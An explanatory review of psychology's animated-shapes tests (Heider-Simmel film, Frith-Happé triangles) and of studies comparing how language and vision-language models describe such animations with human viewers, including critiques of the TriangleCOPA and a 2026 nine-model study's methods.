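# How AI models interpret animated shapes, compared with people

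## The 1944 film, the triangles test and how human answers are scored

People who watch simple shapes move on a screen tend to describe them as characters. They say, for example, that a triangle moving behind a circle is chasing her, or that a circle slipping through a gap in a wall is hiding. Psychologists have studied this habit since 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel of Smith College showed students a short silent film of two triangles and a circle. Clinicians and researchers still use such animations to assess how well someone infers other people's mental states. More recently, researchers have begun giving AI models these kinds of animations, or written descriptions of them, and comparing the models' answers with people's.

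These comparisons involve two kinds of AI model. A language model has learned from a large body of text to write text in response to text. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images or video as input.

In psychology, intention attribution means describing or explaining something's movement by what it wants, plans or is trying to do. Theory of mind is the ability to infer mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Morales-Badér, Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, distinguish the two by correctness. Theory of mind requires getting the other's mental state right, but intention attribution doesn't. For example, a driver who thinks the car won't start out of spite has attributed an intention to it, even though the car has no intentions.

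### The Heider-Simmel film

Heider and Simmel made their film for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) by photographing cardboard shapes on a lit glass plate, moving them a short distance and photographing them again. It runs for about two and a half minutes. The shapes are a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle, and the only other thing on screen is a rectangle, "the house", with a section that opens and closes like a door.

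The large triangle goes into the house and shuts the door. The small triangle and the circle arrive. The large triangle comes out and fights the small one while the circle goes into the house. The large triangle follows the circle in and chases it from corner to corner until the small triangle opens the door. The circle gets out, and the pair shut the large triangle in. It gets out and chases them twice around the house. After they leave the screen, the large triangle hits the walls of the house until the walls break.

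Many of the words in that summary, such as "fights" and "chases", are already interpretations of the movement. Heider and Simmel used such words in their own list of scenes because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow.

Their viewers were 114 undergraduate women in three groups, and every group saw the film twice. The researchers told 34 women only to write down what happened. They told another 36 to interpret the movements as the actions of persons and gave them ten questions, including what kind of person the big triangle was and why the circle went into the house. The remaining 44 got the same instruction and four of the questions, but saw the film in reverse.

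Of the 34 people given the open instruction, one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though even she called the triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described animate beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story.

Later accounts often overstate this result. Gottschall (2021), in *Our storytelling nature*, writes that all 114 viewers were simply asked to describe what they saw and that 97 per cent of them saw a story. That percentage matches the 111 people who described animate action, but 80 of the 114 had been told to see the shapes as people. The evidence for a spontaneous habit comes from the other 34 viewers, of whom 33 described animate action and only a little over half produced anything like a plot.

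The answers from the 36 viewers who were asked the ten questions are more useful for showing how far people agree. All but one of these viewers used a word such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 said the circle went into the house for protection or out of fear. They disagreed about the cause of the fight. Eighteen saw two men fighting over a woman, and 11 blamed the large triangle's character, including one who described it as a witch after two children. Another viewer saw an angry mother whose children had come home late. The viewers therefore agreed closely on who did what to whom, but much less on why. Any comparison with a model has to allow for this, since people also give unusual explanations of the fight.

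Heider and Simmel traced much of the agreement to timing. In the fight, the large triangle moves quickly up to the small one and stops on contact, and at that moment the small one starts to move in the same direction. Viewers see the shape that moved first as hitting the other. When a triangle and the door move together, timing doesn't show which is pushing which. Viewers always took the triangle to be moving the door, and Heider and Simmel's explanation is that the door never moves by itself elsewhere in the film.

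The motives viewers see depend on even more of the surrounding film. When the circle enters the house, most viewers who gave a reason called it hiding, because a fight is going on outside. When the large triangle moves through the same door in the same way, they called it pursuit, probably because a chase comes next.

This account held up fairly well when the film was run backwards. The small triangle now hit the large one instead of being hit by it, and the door still never moved any of the shapes. All but two of the 44 viewers described human actions, as their instructions required, but their stories varied so much that Heider and Simmel gave up counting them. One viewer described a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another described a mother and father fighting over a child who won't come out of a room. Almost everyone had seen a chase around the house when the film ran forwards,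 but only 13 of the 42 usable reports on the reversed film explicitly mentioned one. In four of those, the small triangle and the circle chased the large triangle. In five, the large triangle led them, in one case as a landlord showing his house to tenants.

The film shows the same shapes in the same positions whether it runs forward or backward, but most of the agreement among viewers disappeared when the order was reversed. This is good evidence that they were responding to the sequence of movements and not just to a big pointed shape beside two small ones.

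The loss of agreement may have another cause, though. In his 1983 autobiography, quoted by Gottschall, Heider recalled thinking of the small triangle and the circle as lovers or friends and of the large triangle as a bully, so the forward film had a rough story built into it that the reversed film lacked. Gordon and Roemmele (2014), in *An Authoring Tool for Movies in the Style of Heider and Simmel*, point out that the students lived in the years of *Pinocchio* and *Bambi* and would naturally have heard "what happened in the picture" as a question about the story the animators intended. On this reading, the students were following the conventions of cartoons, and their answers are weaker evidence of how people perceive movement in general. We can't tell from the 1944 results which of the two readings is right.

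The film has nevertheless become the standard. Ratajska, Brown and Chabris (2020) reported in *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* that the 1944 paper had been cited over 3,000 times and that many researchers still used the original black-and-white film. They made 32 new colour films to test whether the effect depended on the original.

### The Frith-Happé animations

Unlike the Heider-Simmel film, the Frith-Happé animations, which Abell, Happé and Frith published in 2000, have agreed correct answers and include comparison clips in which the shapes move without any purpose. The set has twelve clips, four of each of three kinds. Each clip lasts 34 to 45 seconds and shows a large red triangle and a small blue one.

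In a random clip, the triangles drift about and bounce like billiard balls, and neither responds to the other. In a goal-directed clip, they interact physically by chasing, fighting, following or dancing. In a mental-state clip, one triangle acts to change what the other thinks or feels, by coaxing, mocking, surprising or seducing it. In the coaxing clip, for example, the small blue triangle is reluctant to go outside and the large red one persuades it to. Viewers have to infer all of this from movement, since the triangles have no faces and the clips have no words.

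The mental-state clips alone cannot distinguish a perceptive viewer from one who sees minds in everything, because both would talk about persuasion and teasing. The random clips help identify the second viewer, who would see minds in those too. The goal-directed clips test whether a viewer can follow an animation and put it into words. If a viewer describes the chase well but has little to say about the coaxing, the difficulty probably lies with mental states.

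The three kinds also differ in simpler ways. *Windows to the Social Mind* (Chahboun, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that measured how the triangles move and found that they move less and are more often close together in clips with more intentional content. A viewer or a computer program could therefore partly sort the clips by speed and distance without knowing what persuasion is.

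### Scoring a description

After each clip, the participant says or writes what happened, and a rater scores the answer. Most studies use scales from *Movement and Mind* (Castelli, 2000), a brain-imaging study of people watching such animations. One scale, the intentionality score, measures from 0 to 5 how far the description uses the language of deliberate action and mental states. Another, the appropriateness score, measures how well the description fits what the clip's makers meant it to show.

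The steps of the intentionality score below follow the wording in *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* (Andersen, Rimvall and colleagues, 2022). The example words come from Chahboun and colleagues.

| Score | What the description contains | Example words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Movement that is not deliberate | floating |
| 1 | Deliberate action that involves no one else | walking, swimming |
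| 2 | Deliberate action with another | fighting, following |
| 3 | Deliberate action in response to the other's action | chasing, holding |
| 4 | Deliberate action in response to the other's mental state | discussing, encouraging |
| 5 | Deliberate action with the goal of affecting the other's mental state | convincing, cheating |

The important boundary is between 3 and 4, where descriptions begin to credit one triangle with some grasp of the other's mind. Andersen and colleagues pair scores of 0 and 1 with random clips, 2 and 3 with goal-directed clips, and 4 and 5 with mental-state clips. The smaller steps can depend on a single verb. Describing the same few seconds as "chasing" rather than "following" raises the score from 2 to 3.

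Studies score appropriateness on different scales, so their raw figures are not always comparable. Andersen and colleagues score it from 0 to 3, as do Zunhammer, Halski and colleagues (2015) in *Theory of Mind and Emotional Awareness in Chronic Somatoform Pain Patients*, while Chahboun and colleagues use a maximum of 2.

Suppose four people watch the coaxing clip, and a rater uses the scale that stops at 2.

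"The triangles moved about" gets 0 for intentionality. Its appropriateness is low as well, because it leaves out both the reluctance and the persuasion.

"The big one pushed the little one out" scores about 2 for intentionality because it describes a deliberate action with another shape. A score of 1 for appropriateness seems right, because Chahboun and colleagues give almost the same sentence as an example of a less appropriate description, one that covers only part of the story.

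"The big one is coaxing the little one out" scores 5 for intentionality because coaxing is an attempt to change someone's mind. It also gets full marks for appropriateness because it conveys the little one's reluctance to come out.

The description "The big one is tricking the little one into giving up its house" also gets 5 for intentionality, but its appropriateness score should be low because the clip shows no trickery.

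The last two answers get the same intentionality score because it measures attribution, whether or not the attribution is correct. The appropriateness score comes closer to measuring theory of mind in the strict sense. This difference showed up in the first study with the clips, where, according to Chahboun and colleagues, the autistic children talked about mental states but tended to choose ones that didn't fit.

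It also explains why a high intentionality score on a random clip counts as an error. Someone who watches two triangles bounce around and writes that the blue one is teasing the red one scores 5 for intentionality, even though the clip's makers intended no mental states. According to Andersen and colleagues, intentionality should be low on random clips, moderate on goal-directed clips and high on mental-state clips, while appropriateness should be high on all of them. Adding up intentionality scores over all twelve clips and treating a higher total as better would reward this mistake.

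People seldom attribute intentions to shapes that move at random. In the five studies that Morales-Bader and colleagues compared, average intentionality scores ran from 0.12 to 0.47 on random clips, from 2.21 to 2.64 on goal-directed clips and from 2.73 to 3.80 on mental-state clips. The habit that Heider and Simmel described therefore depends on how the shapes move. The same sort of person who sees one triangle as a bully will describe two randomly moving triangles as bouncing. The goal-directed and mental-state ranges nearly touch, and both are well above the random range.

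### What the test measures

Researchers treat the triangles test as a measure of theory of mind, in particular the ability to read mental states from movement alone. In *What Do You Have in Mind?*, Eddy (2019) includes it among the twelve most popular measures of social cognition in neuropsychiatric research. She values it because people taking it mention mental states spontaneously. A false-belief test instead uses a direct question about what someone with a mistaken belief will do.

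Raters can apply the scales consistently. In Zunhammer and colleagues' study, two raters' scores correlated at 0.82 for intentionality and 0.86 for appropriateness. It is more doubtful that the scores measure one stable ability. Andersen and colleagues gave the test to 1,546 Danish adolescents and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who do well on one clip also do well on the others. For intentionality, it was low on both the mental-state clips (0.51) and the goal-directed ones (0.30). Most of these adolescents answered appropriately, which leaves little variation to measure, but Andersen and colleagues still call the test's use in the general population questionable. They also cite a meta-analysis of 3,099 people in which autistic participants did only slightly worse than others, including on the control clips. If that finding is right, the test also measures something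 besides mental-state reasoning.

The scores partly reflect how much people say. Among the 60 adults whom Zunhammer and colleagues tested, longer answers tended to score higher, with word count correlating at 0.40 with intentionality and 0.34 with appropriateness. A language model that writes a full paragraph about every clip may therefore start with an advantage unrelated to how it interprets the movement.

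The wording of the task also affects scores. Morales-Bader and colleagues presented the triangles as people, Mr. X and Mr. Y, to 42 students and compared their answers with those of students who had no such label. The label raised intentionality scores on the random and goal-directed clips but did not change them on the mental-state clips. Calling the shapes "characters" in a model's instructions could plausibly have the same effect, and so produce the random-clip error before the model processes the clip.

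Answers are scored against what the animations' makers had in mind. According to The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels*, even neurotypical viewers disagree about which of the Frith-Happé animations seem social. Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) also reports that people lean towards seeing interactions as social but don't always agree on which ones are.

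Ordinary viewers don't get full marks against the key. In *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind*, Moraitopoulou, Pickard and colleagues (2024) had adolescents type descriptions of the four mental-state clips. The non-autistic adolescents averaged 0.94 out of 2 for accuracy, the study's name for appropriateness. The healthy adults in the study by Zunhammer and colleagues did better and scored 8.1 out of 12. A perfect appropriateness score would mean that a model agrees with the makers of the clips more than people do, not that it interprets the clips as people do.

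### How an animation reaches a model

A person sees a clip as continuous movement, but a vision-language model usually receives it as a series of still frames. Software picks out these frames at intervals and passes them to the model with the written question. Morales-Bader and colleagues give the frame rate of the original triangle clips as about 10 frames a second, so a 40-second clip holds around 400 frames. Sampling one frame a second would leave 40.

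Stills taken a second apart may be enough to show that two triangles stay close together, but it is less clear that they can show a blow of the kind Heider and Simmel analysed. Interpreting such a blow depends on which shape was moving at the moment of contact, and two stills can show the triangles before and after they touch without showing which one struck the other.

A text-only language model can't process video frames, so someone has to describe the movement in words. A person who writes "chases" when "moves behind" would be enough has already done part of the interpretation that the test is supposed to measure.

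## The TriangleCOPA questions, in words and in video

TriangleCOPA is a set of 100 two-choice questions about short animations in the style of the Heider-Simmel film. Each question comes with a written description and a video of the animation, so researchers can give a model either one and compare its answers. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on the TriangleCOPA Benchmark* (Chemburkar, Feng and Gordon, 2024) tested two early vision-language models both ways. Both models did much better with the written descriptions.

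The animations have the same three shapes and box with a door as the 1944 film. *An Integrated Evaluation of Perception, Interpretation, and Narration* (Maslan, Roemmele and Gordon, 2015) describes making 100 such films to help develop AI systems that combine perception, reasoning and language. "COPA" stands for Choice of Plausible Alternatives, an older set of 1,000 text questions on which TriangleCOPA was modeled.

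In question 83, the two triangles are next to each other when a circle "runs by and pushes the small triangle". The big triangle chases the circle, and the question is why. The correct answer is that the big triangle is angry about the push and is trying to catch the circle. The other option is that it and the circle are friends and it wants to say hello.

The correct answer to each question is the one people chose. *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior* (Gordon, 2016) reports that several human raters had to agree perfectly on the answer. Unlike the original film, the questions therefore have agreed answers, so researchers can use them to compare programs.

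The format also limits what the test can measure. Heider and Simmel's viewers often disagreed about motives, but TriangleCOPA includes a question about a motive only where the raters all rejected one of the two explanations. In question 83, both answers give the shapes feelings or wishes, so a model cannot describe the scene in purely geometric terms. The questions therefore test whether a model can pick the more sensible motive, not whether it would see the shapes as characters unprompted.

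### The three conditions and the scores

The two vision-language models were GPT-4V, from OpenAI, and LLaVA-1.5, a publicly downloadable model that Chemburkar and colleagues ran in compressed form. They also tested four text-only language models: Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral AI, and Gemma 7B and Gemma Instruct 7B from Google.

In the basic condition, a model received the whole written question, including the description and both answers, and an instruction to answer from the information given. Several models had struggled in early trials with questions about the behaviour of triangles and circles, so the second condition added an instruction to treat the shapes as if they were real people. Heider and Simmel gave most of their viewers a similar instruction.

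In the video condition, the models got the same instruction and two answers, but a series of frames replaced the description. Chemburkar and colleagues took a fixed number of frames from each video at equal intervals, though they don't give the number. They also removed the question, such as why the big triangle chases the circle, and told the model to choose the option that seemed most correct according to the video.

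| Model | Basic text | Text, shapes treated as people | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 83 | not tested |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84 | 98 | not tested |
| Gemma 7B | 67 | 68 | not tested |
| Gemma Instruct 7B | 78 | 77 | not tested |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-4V | 90 | 100 | 64 |

The scores are correct answers out of 100, and a refusal counted as wrong. GPT-4V and Mixtral scored 10 and 14 points higher when told to treat the shapes as people, but both had refused several questions in the basic condition, so part of the gain may come from refusing less often. The other four models' scores changed by only one to five points.

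Someone who guessed on all 100 two-choice questions would average 50 correct answers and would score between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time. The chance of scoring 64 or more by guessing is about 1 in 300, so GPT-4V, which scored 64, was almost certainly not just guessing. The chance of scoring 53 or more by guessing is about 31 per cent, so LLaVA-1.5's score of 53 is not good evidence that it got any information from the frames. The 95 per cent ranges for the two scores overlap (roughly 54 to 73 for GPT-4V and 43 to 62 for LLaVA-1.5), and the 11-point gap is too small to establish that GPT-4V was better on video.

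GPT-4V's score of 64 is also less impressive than it may sound, because a model that worked out 28 of the answers and guessed the other 72 would be expected to score the same.

A model that guessed would be expected to get 50 questions right only if it answered all 100. If LLaVA-1.5 refused ten of the video questions, for example, its 53 correct answers came from 90 attempts, which would be slightly better evidence that it was using the frames. Chemburkar and colleagues mention refusals mainly as a problem with the basic condition and give no counts.

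The difference between scores on text and on video frames is far too large to be due to chance. With the added instruction, GPT-4V answered every question correctly from the text, including the 36 it missed on video. LLaVA-1.5 scored 34 points lower on video than on text.

### What the description has already done

To answer question 83 from the video, a viewer first has to recognize from the movement that the circle pushed the small triangle and that the big triangle is chasing the circle. The viewer then has to infer a motive from those actions. The written version already describes the actions with the words "pushes" and "chases", so the reader only has to infer the motive.

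The same events could be described without those verbs. The circle moves up to the small triangle and touches it, and the small triangle starts to move in the same direction. The circle keeps going, and the big triangle then moves along the same path behind it. A reader of this version has to infer the push from the timing, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did with the blows in the fight. The reader also has to decide whether the big triangle is chasing the circle or only following it. If it is only following, the answer about wanting to say hello becomes much more plausible.

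Other questions depend on their verbs even more. In question 88, a small triangle kisses a big one, and the choice is whether the small triangle loves or hates the big one. On screen, a kiss can't be much more than one shape touching another, and a punch is also one shape touching another. The word "kisses" tells readers which kind of touch it is, which makes the question easy.

Two programs written before vision-language models existed show how well a system can answer the questions from the named actions alone, without the videos. Gordon's 2016 program works from a coded version of each question. For question 83, the code lists three events in order: the circle approaches the small triangle, the circle pushes it, and the big triangle chases the circle. The program then looks for the most probable set of assumptions that would explain all three events.

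To make this possible, Gordon wrote 136 rules about everyday psychology by hand and gave each a probability from his own intuition. The best explanation of question 83 uses these:

- Someone who wants to attack another person will approach them (0.3) and push them (0.1).
- Someone who is angry at another person will chase them (0.2).
- Someone who likes the victim of an attack will be angry at the attacker (0.9).

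The program also has to assume that the circle has a goal (0.5), that the goal is an attack (0.1) and that the big triangle likes the small one (0.2). Multiplying the seven probabilities gives 0.000054. The program uses this number only to rank explanations, and this one ranked highest. It includes the big triangle's anger at the circle, which is the correct answer.

The program solved 91 of the 100 questions in this way. Gordon acknowledges that he wrote the rules to fit these questions, so the score is weak evidence of how the program would do on new ones. It does show that a list of named actions, combined with some everyday knowledge, is nearly always enough to choose the right answer. None of the rules describes what an action such as a push looks like, because Gordon regarded recognising actions in video as a separate problem that would distract from the reasoning.

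A cruder program scored somewhat lower but used much less knowledge. Kalluri and Gervás, in *Affinity-based Interpretation of Triangle Social Scenarios* (2017), gave their program a table showing how likely each of the 119 terms in the coded questions and answers is between characters whose relationship is unpleasant, neutral or pleasant. Arguing, for example, gets 0.50 for unpleasant and 0.25 for each of the others. The program updates its estimate of the relationship after each event, then picks the answer that fits the estimate best. In question 10, a triangle and a circle argue and the circle leaves the room. The program estimates that their relationship is unpleasant, so it picks "annoyed" over "happy".

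Kalluri and Gervás left out 20 questions that their method couldn't handle, 11 because they involved negation and 9 because they had only one character. Of the other 80, the program got 59 right and 8 wrong, and left 13 undecided. Random guesses on those 13 would have brought the total to about 65 or 66 right, or 82 per cent. They too wrote their table by hand for this question set. Even so, a large share of TriangleCOPA can be solved by noticing whether the verbs are friendly or hostile.

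The questions this program couldn't answer are better tests of reasoning about motives. In question 2, a triangle sees a circle and starts shaking, and the choice is between "scared" and "upset". Both are unpleasant, so the table doesn't distinguish them. In question 72, the big triangle is out walking with the little triangle when a circle picks up the little one and runs off with it. The program has no basis for inferring how the big triangle feels, because the big triangle and the circle haven't done anything to each other. When told to treat the shapes as people, GPT-4V answered all 100 questions correctly from the text, including these two. That is evidence of some competence with motives, although Chemburkar and colleagues caution that the questions may have been in the models' training data.

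Question 100, which Gordon's program fails, shows most directly how a description can supply the interpretation. A circle knocks on the door, and a triangle goes to the door but "hesitates to open it". The correct answer is that the triangle feels conflicted. The coded version ends with the triangle approaching the door, because nothing observable happens after that, and the program can't reach the answer. As Gordon points out, the hesitation is part of the interpretation. On the screen, the triangle only stops moving. A language model given the English text doesn't have to detect the pause or interpret it, because the writer has already called it hesitation.

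Gordon's program for interpreting the 1944 film also starts with movement that has already been sorted into actions. He described it in 2025 in *Logical Abduction as a Computational Model of Narrative*. The program takes a list of 76 actions, such as the small triangle opening the door, and interprets them with 81 rules. It arrives at roughly the story most of Heider and Simmel's viewers told. Gordon says that he engineered the rules for this film and that they wouldn't work on any other.

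### Why the video scores are hard to interpret

The models probably did worse on video because they couldn't make out what the shapes were doing. Chemburkar and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they asked the two models further questions about the videos, both had trouble even with where the three characters were in relation to each other and to the box. They give no figures for these questions. A model that can't tell whether the circle is inside the box is unlikely to work out that the circle is hiding there.

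However, the video condition, unlike the text conditions, also left out the question, which may itself have made the task harder. In question 44, a triangle opens the door, steps outside and starts to shake, and the question is why it is shaking. The two answers are that the triangle is upset and that it is cold. Without the question, the model isn't told that it has to explain the shaking. Gordon's program had a similar difficulty. Seven of its nine errors concerned how characters felt about what had happened, and he attributed these to the coded versions leaving out the question.

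Putting the question back would create a different problem, because many questions name the action. For example, "Why does the big triangle chase the circle?" reveals that there was a chase. A fairer question would be "Why did the big triangle move as it did after the circle left?", which identifies the right moment without naming the action.

The study also has no human scores for the video condition, because Chemburkar and colleagues didn't show people the sampled frames with the question removed. The raters' agreement is the reason for treating 100 as the human level, but people might do very well from the frames alone and still not get all 100 right. The models' 64 and 53 should be compared with people's scores in that same condition.

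A more serious gap is that Chemburkar and colleagues report no baseline in which a model sees only the two answers, without the description or frames. The comparison with 50 assumes that the answers alone contain no clues, but some clearly do. The correct answer to question 83 mentions that the circle pushed the small triangle and that the big triangle is trying to catch it. A model could choose it without any frames because anger after a push is a more familiar story than running after a friend to say hello. The correct answer to question 35 also includes part of the plot, that the circle is "exhausted from running", while the wrong one says it is sleepy. Other pairs, such as "happy" and "angry" in question 12, contain no such detail.

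The answers-only score could change how we interpret GPT-4V's 64. If the model scored 50 from the answers alone, the frames would account for the other 14 points. If it scored 60, the frames would account for only four, which is well within the range of chance. If it scored 64, there would be no evidence that it had used the video. The same test would show how much of the 100 in the text conditions came from the description. It might also expose a model that had memorised the questions, because the two answers could be enough for it to recognise them.

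A second check would pair each set of answers with frames from a different question's video, so that the model got the same kind of input but with irrelevant pictures. If the score stayed near 64, that would mean the right video hadn't been helping.

### Later models

A search for the benchmark by name found no scores for later models, and Gordon's list of publications has no evaluation of TriangleCOPA after the 2024 one. GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2023. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since then, so we can't infer from those two models' scores how a current model would do on the videos. Repeating the study would cost little, since it needs only 100 short videos and their answers, and adding an answers-only run would cost very little more.

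## Nine vision-language models describe the Frith-Happé triangles

In August 2026, Zhang, Sun and two colleagues at the University of Maryland published a study of much newer models, *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. They asked nine vision-language models to describe the twelve Frith-Happé animations in their own words. On the mental-state clips, every model scored lower on average than adults without autism for both intentionality and appropriateness.

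Unlike TriangleCOPA's two-choice questions, this task leaves a model free to describe moving triangles and nothing more.

### What the models and the judges received

The nine models were Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, Grok 4.3 from xAI, Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI and Qwen 3.5 Plus from Alibaba.

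The researchers gave the models each clip as a single picture rather than a video. The picture contained 16 stills, taken at equal intervals and arranged in four rows of four, with a number in the corner of each to show its place in the sequence. The clips last about 20 seconds, so the stills were roughly 1.2 seconds apart. In one mental-state clip, a triangle keeps following another, which bobs and changes direction in response. People often call this coaxing or mocking. A bob that takes half a second can fall entirely between two stills.

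Zhang and colleagues chose this format after trying nine ways of showing three of the clips to Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model that accepts video directly. They scored its descriptions and compared each format's scores with those from video. The scores from the grid of 16 stills were 85.8 per cent similar. A sequence of 64 separate stills reached 88.2 per cent but needed nearly twelve times as much input. This similarity, found with one model on three clips, doesn't show that the grid preserves what a person would see, because Gemini 2.5 Pro may also miss much of the movement in the video.

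The instructions were to describe what happens in the animation, and they did not name the kind of clip or use any words for mental states. Each model described each clip three times, for 324 descriptions in all.

Three smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B, then scored each description from 0 to 5 for intentionality and from 0 to 3 for appropriateness. Like Castelli's human raters, these judges knew which kind of clip each description was about and had a one-sentence summary of its plot. They didn't know which model had written the description.

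### Scores on the mental-state clips

| | Intentionality | Appropriateness | Distance from typical adults | Distance from autistic adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 | 1.59 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 1.17 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 0.92 | 1.81 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 1.08 | 2.22 | 0.94 |
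| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 3.31 | 1.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 3.64 | 1.93 |
| Average of the nine models | 2.31 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0.73 |
| Typical adults | 4.3 | 1.7 | – | 1.84 |
| Autistic adults | 2.9 | 0.5 | 1.84 | – |

The models' intentionality scores varied widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 averaged about 3, the score for a deliberate response to another's action. Grok 4.3 averaged 1, the score for deliberate action that involves no one else, so it hardly described the triangles as interacting.

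To compare the models with people, Zhang and colleagues treated the two scores as coordinates on a graph and measured the straight-line distance to each human average. GPT-5.5 is at (3.00, 1.33) and typical adults are at (4.3, 1.7), so the distance is

√((4.3 − 3.00)² + (1.7 − 1.33)²) = √(1.69 + 0.14) = 1.35.

Autistic adults are at (2.9, 0.5), which gives

√((2.9 − 3.00)² + (0.5 − 1.33)²) = √(0.01 + 0.69) = 0.84.

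By this measure GPT-5.5 is closer to the autistic adults, and so are the other eight models.

The distance doesn't show whether a model did better or worse than the people it is compared with. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same as the autistic adults on intentionality, and nearly all of its distance from them comes from its higher appropriateness score. Gemini 3.0 Pro is half as far from them, partly because its descriptions fit the clips less well than GPT-5.5's.

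Nothing in the results supports calling a model autistic. A model can be closer to one group's average than to the other's and still be far from both. Grok 4.3 is nearer to the autistic adults, but its distance from them, 1.93, is greater than the distance between the two groups of people. Zhang and colleagues warn that these are geometric distances to published averages, not clinical assessments.

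We can also compare the models' scores across the types of clip, which doesn't depend on human averages. The nine models averaged 2.57 for appropriateness on the random clips, 1.98 on the goal-directed clips and 0.94 on the mental-state clips. The models, judges and format were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the models describe the mental-state clips less well than the others. The reason is unclear. The models may not recognise persuasion from movement, or the stills may leave out the small movements that convey it.

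The models' average intentionality score rose from 0.92 on the random clips to 1.97 on the goal-directed clips, then only to 2.31 on the mental-state clips. Zhang and colleagues describe this as attributing too little intention. The models did attribute less intention than people to the clips designed to show it, but they attributed slightly more to the random clips. People's average scores for random clips were below 0.5 in all five studies that Morales-Bader and colleagues compared.

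### The judges and the "three times" claim

The abstract states that the models' results on the mental-state clips are "more than three times closer" to those of autistic adults than to those of typical adults. The main figures don't quite support this, since 2.13 divided by 0.73 is 2.9.

The claim does match an earlier set of scores, in which the distances were 1.98 and 0.64, a ratio of 3.1. For those scores, the judges' instructions for each clip included an expected score based on human results. For intentionality on mental-state clips, it was 4 to 5, because typical adults averaged 4.3. In an audit, Zhang and colleagues noticed that this was partly circular, because the judges could see the human result while scoring the models. They removed the expected scores and had the same judges rescore the same descriptions. Average intentionality on the mental-state clips fell from 2.46 to 2.31.

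The original instructions had moved the models' scores closer to those of typical adults, so correcting the instructions widened the reported gap. The researchers found the problem and published both sets of scores.

How the ratio is calculated matters more than the difference between 2.9 and 3.1. Both versions average the nine models' scores first and then measure the distance. Models that scored above the autistic adults' average partly cancel out models that scored below it, so the models' combined average is closer to the autistic adults' average than the individual models typically are. Averaging the nine models' own distances instead gives 2.14 from typical adults and 1.00 from autistic adults, a ratio of only 2.1. For individual models, the ratio ranges from 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

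All of these figures depend on the judge models, since no person rated the descriptions. Zhang and colleagues tested the judges on 14 descriptions with published scores. Five were people's answers from a 2002 study by Castelli and colleagues, and nine were example phrases from the appendix that sets out the scoring scale. All three judges came within half a point of every published score and gave the same scores on five repeats.

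That was a fairly easy test. The nine phrases illustrate the scale the judges were applying, and all 14 descriptions have been in print for more than twenty years, so the judges may have seen them in training. Passing it shows that the judges can apply the scale to clear examples from people, but not that they would agree with human raters about what these nine models wrote.

The judges might also favour models made by their own company, and five of the nine models share a company with a judge. When the researchers left out the scores that judges gave to models from their own company, the median intentionality score for each kind of clip stayed the same. This is only weakly reassuring, because the medians (2, 2 and 1) come from whole-number scores and can stay the same when the averages change.

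### Whether the human averages are comparable

The human averages come from that 2002 study, *Autism, Asperger syndrome and brain mechanisms for the attribution of mental states to animated shapes*, in which ten autistic adults and a comparison group of ten described the clips after watching them in a brain scanner. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, each group's average would have a standard error of about 0.3. The two groups differed by 1.4 points for intentionality, much more than that standard error, but distances given to two decimal places look more precise than they are.

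The judge models rated appropriateness on the 0 to 3 scale from Castelli's 2000 study of six healthy adults. Zhang and colleagues treat the 2002 averages as scores on the same scale, but their own figures give reason to doubt this.

The distances they report for the other clips imply that typical adults averaged about 1.7 for appropriateness on the goal-directed clips and 1.8 on the random clips. Typical adults should score near the maximum on random clips, because "they drift about" is an adequate description. A score of 1.8 is near the maximum only if the scale stops at 2 rather than 3. The models averaged 2.57 on these clips. If both scores are out of 3, the models were far better than people at describing aimless movement, which seems unlikely.

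If the 2002 averages are out of 2, like the scores of Chahboun and colleagues, multiplying them by 1.5 would put them roughly on the judges' scale. The averages for the mental-state clips would then be 2.55 for typical adults and 0.75 for autistic adults. The models' average would be 2.56 from typical adults and 0.61 from autistic adults, which would strengthen the main result.

However, the same conversion would undermine another finding. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' average is closer to the autistic adults' average only on the mental-state clips, which suggests a difficulty specific to mental states. After the conversion, the models' average is closer to theirs on all three kinds of clip, though only slightly on the random ones. The scoring instructions from the 2002 study would show which scale applies.

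The people in that study also watched longer clips. The models' stills came from versions that Dureux, Zanini and colleagues (2023) had cut to 19.5 seconds for *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets*. Dureux and her team checked that the short versions still worked on people. Brain activity in ten viewers resembled that of 496 people in an earlier project, which had also used shortened clips. A separate group of 11 people held each gaze longer on the mental-state clips (433 milliseconds on average) than on the random ones (308 milliseconds).

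Those results show that people respond differently to the different kinds of short clip, but not that they would describe a short clip as fully as a long one. A story of persuasion may be harder to follow in half the time. The obvious control would be to show people the same grids of 16 stills and have the same judges score their descriptions.

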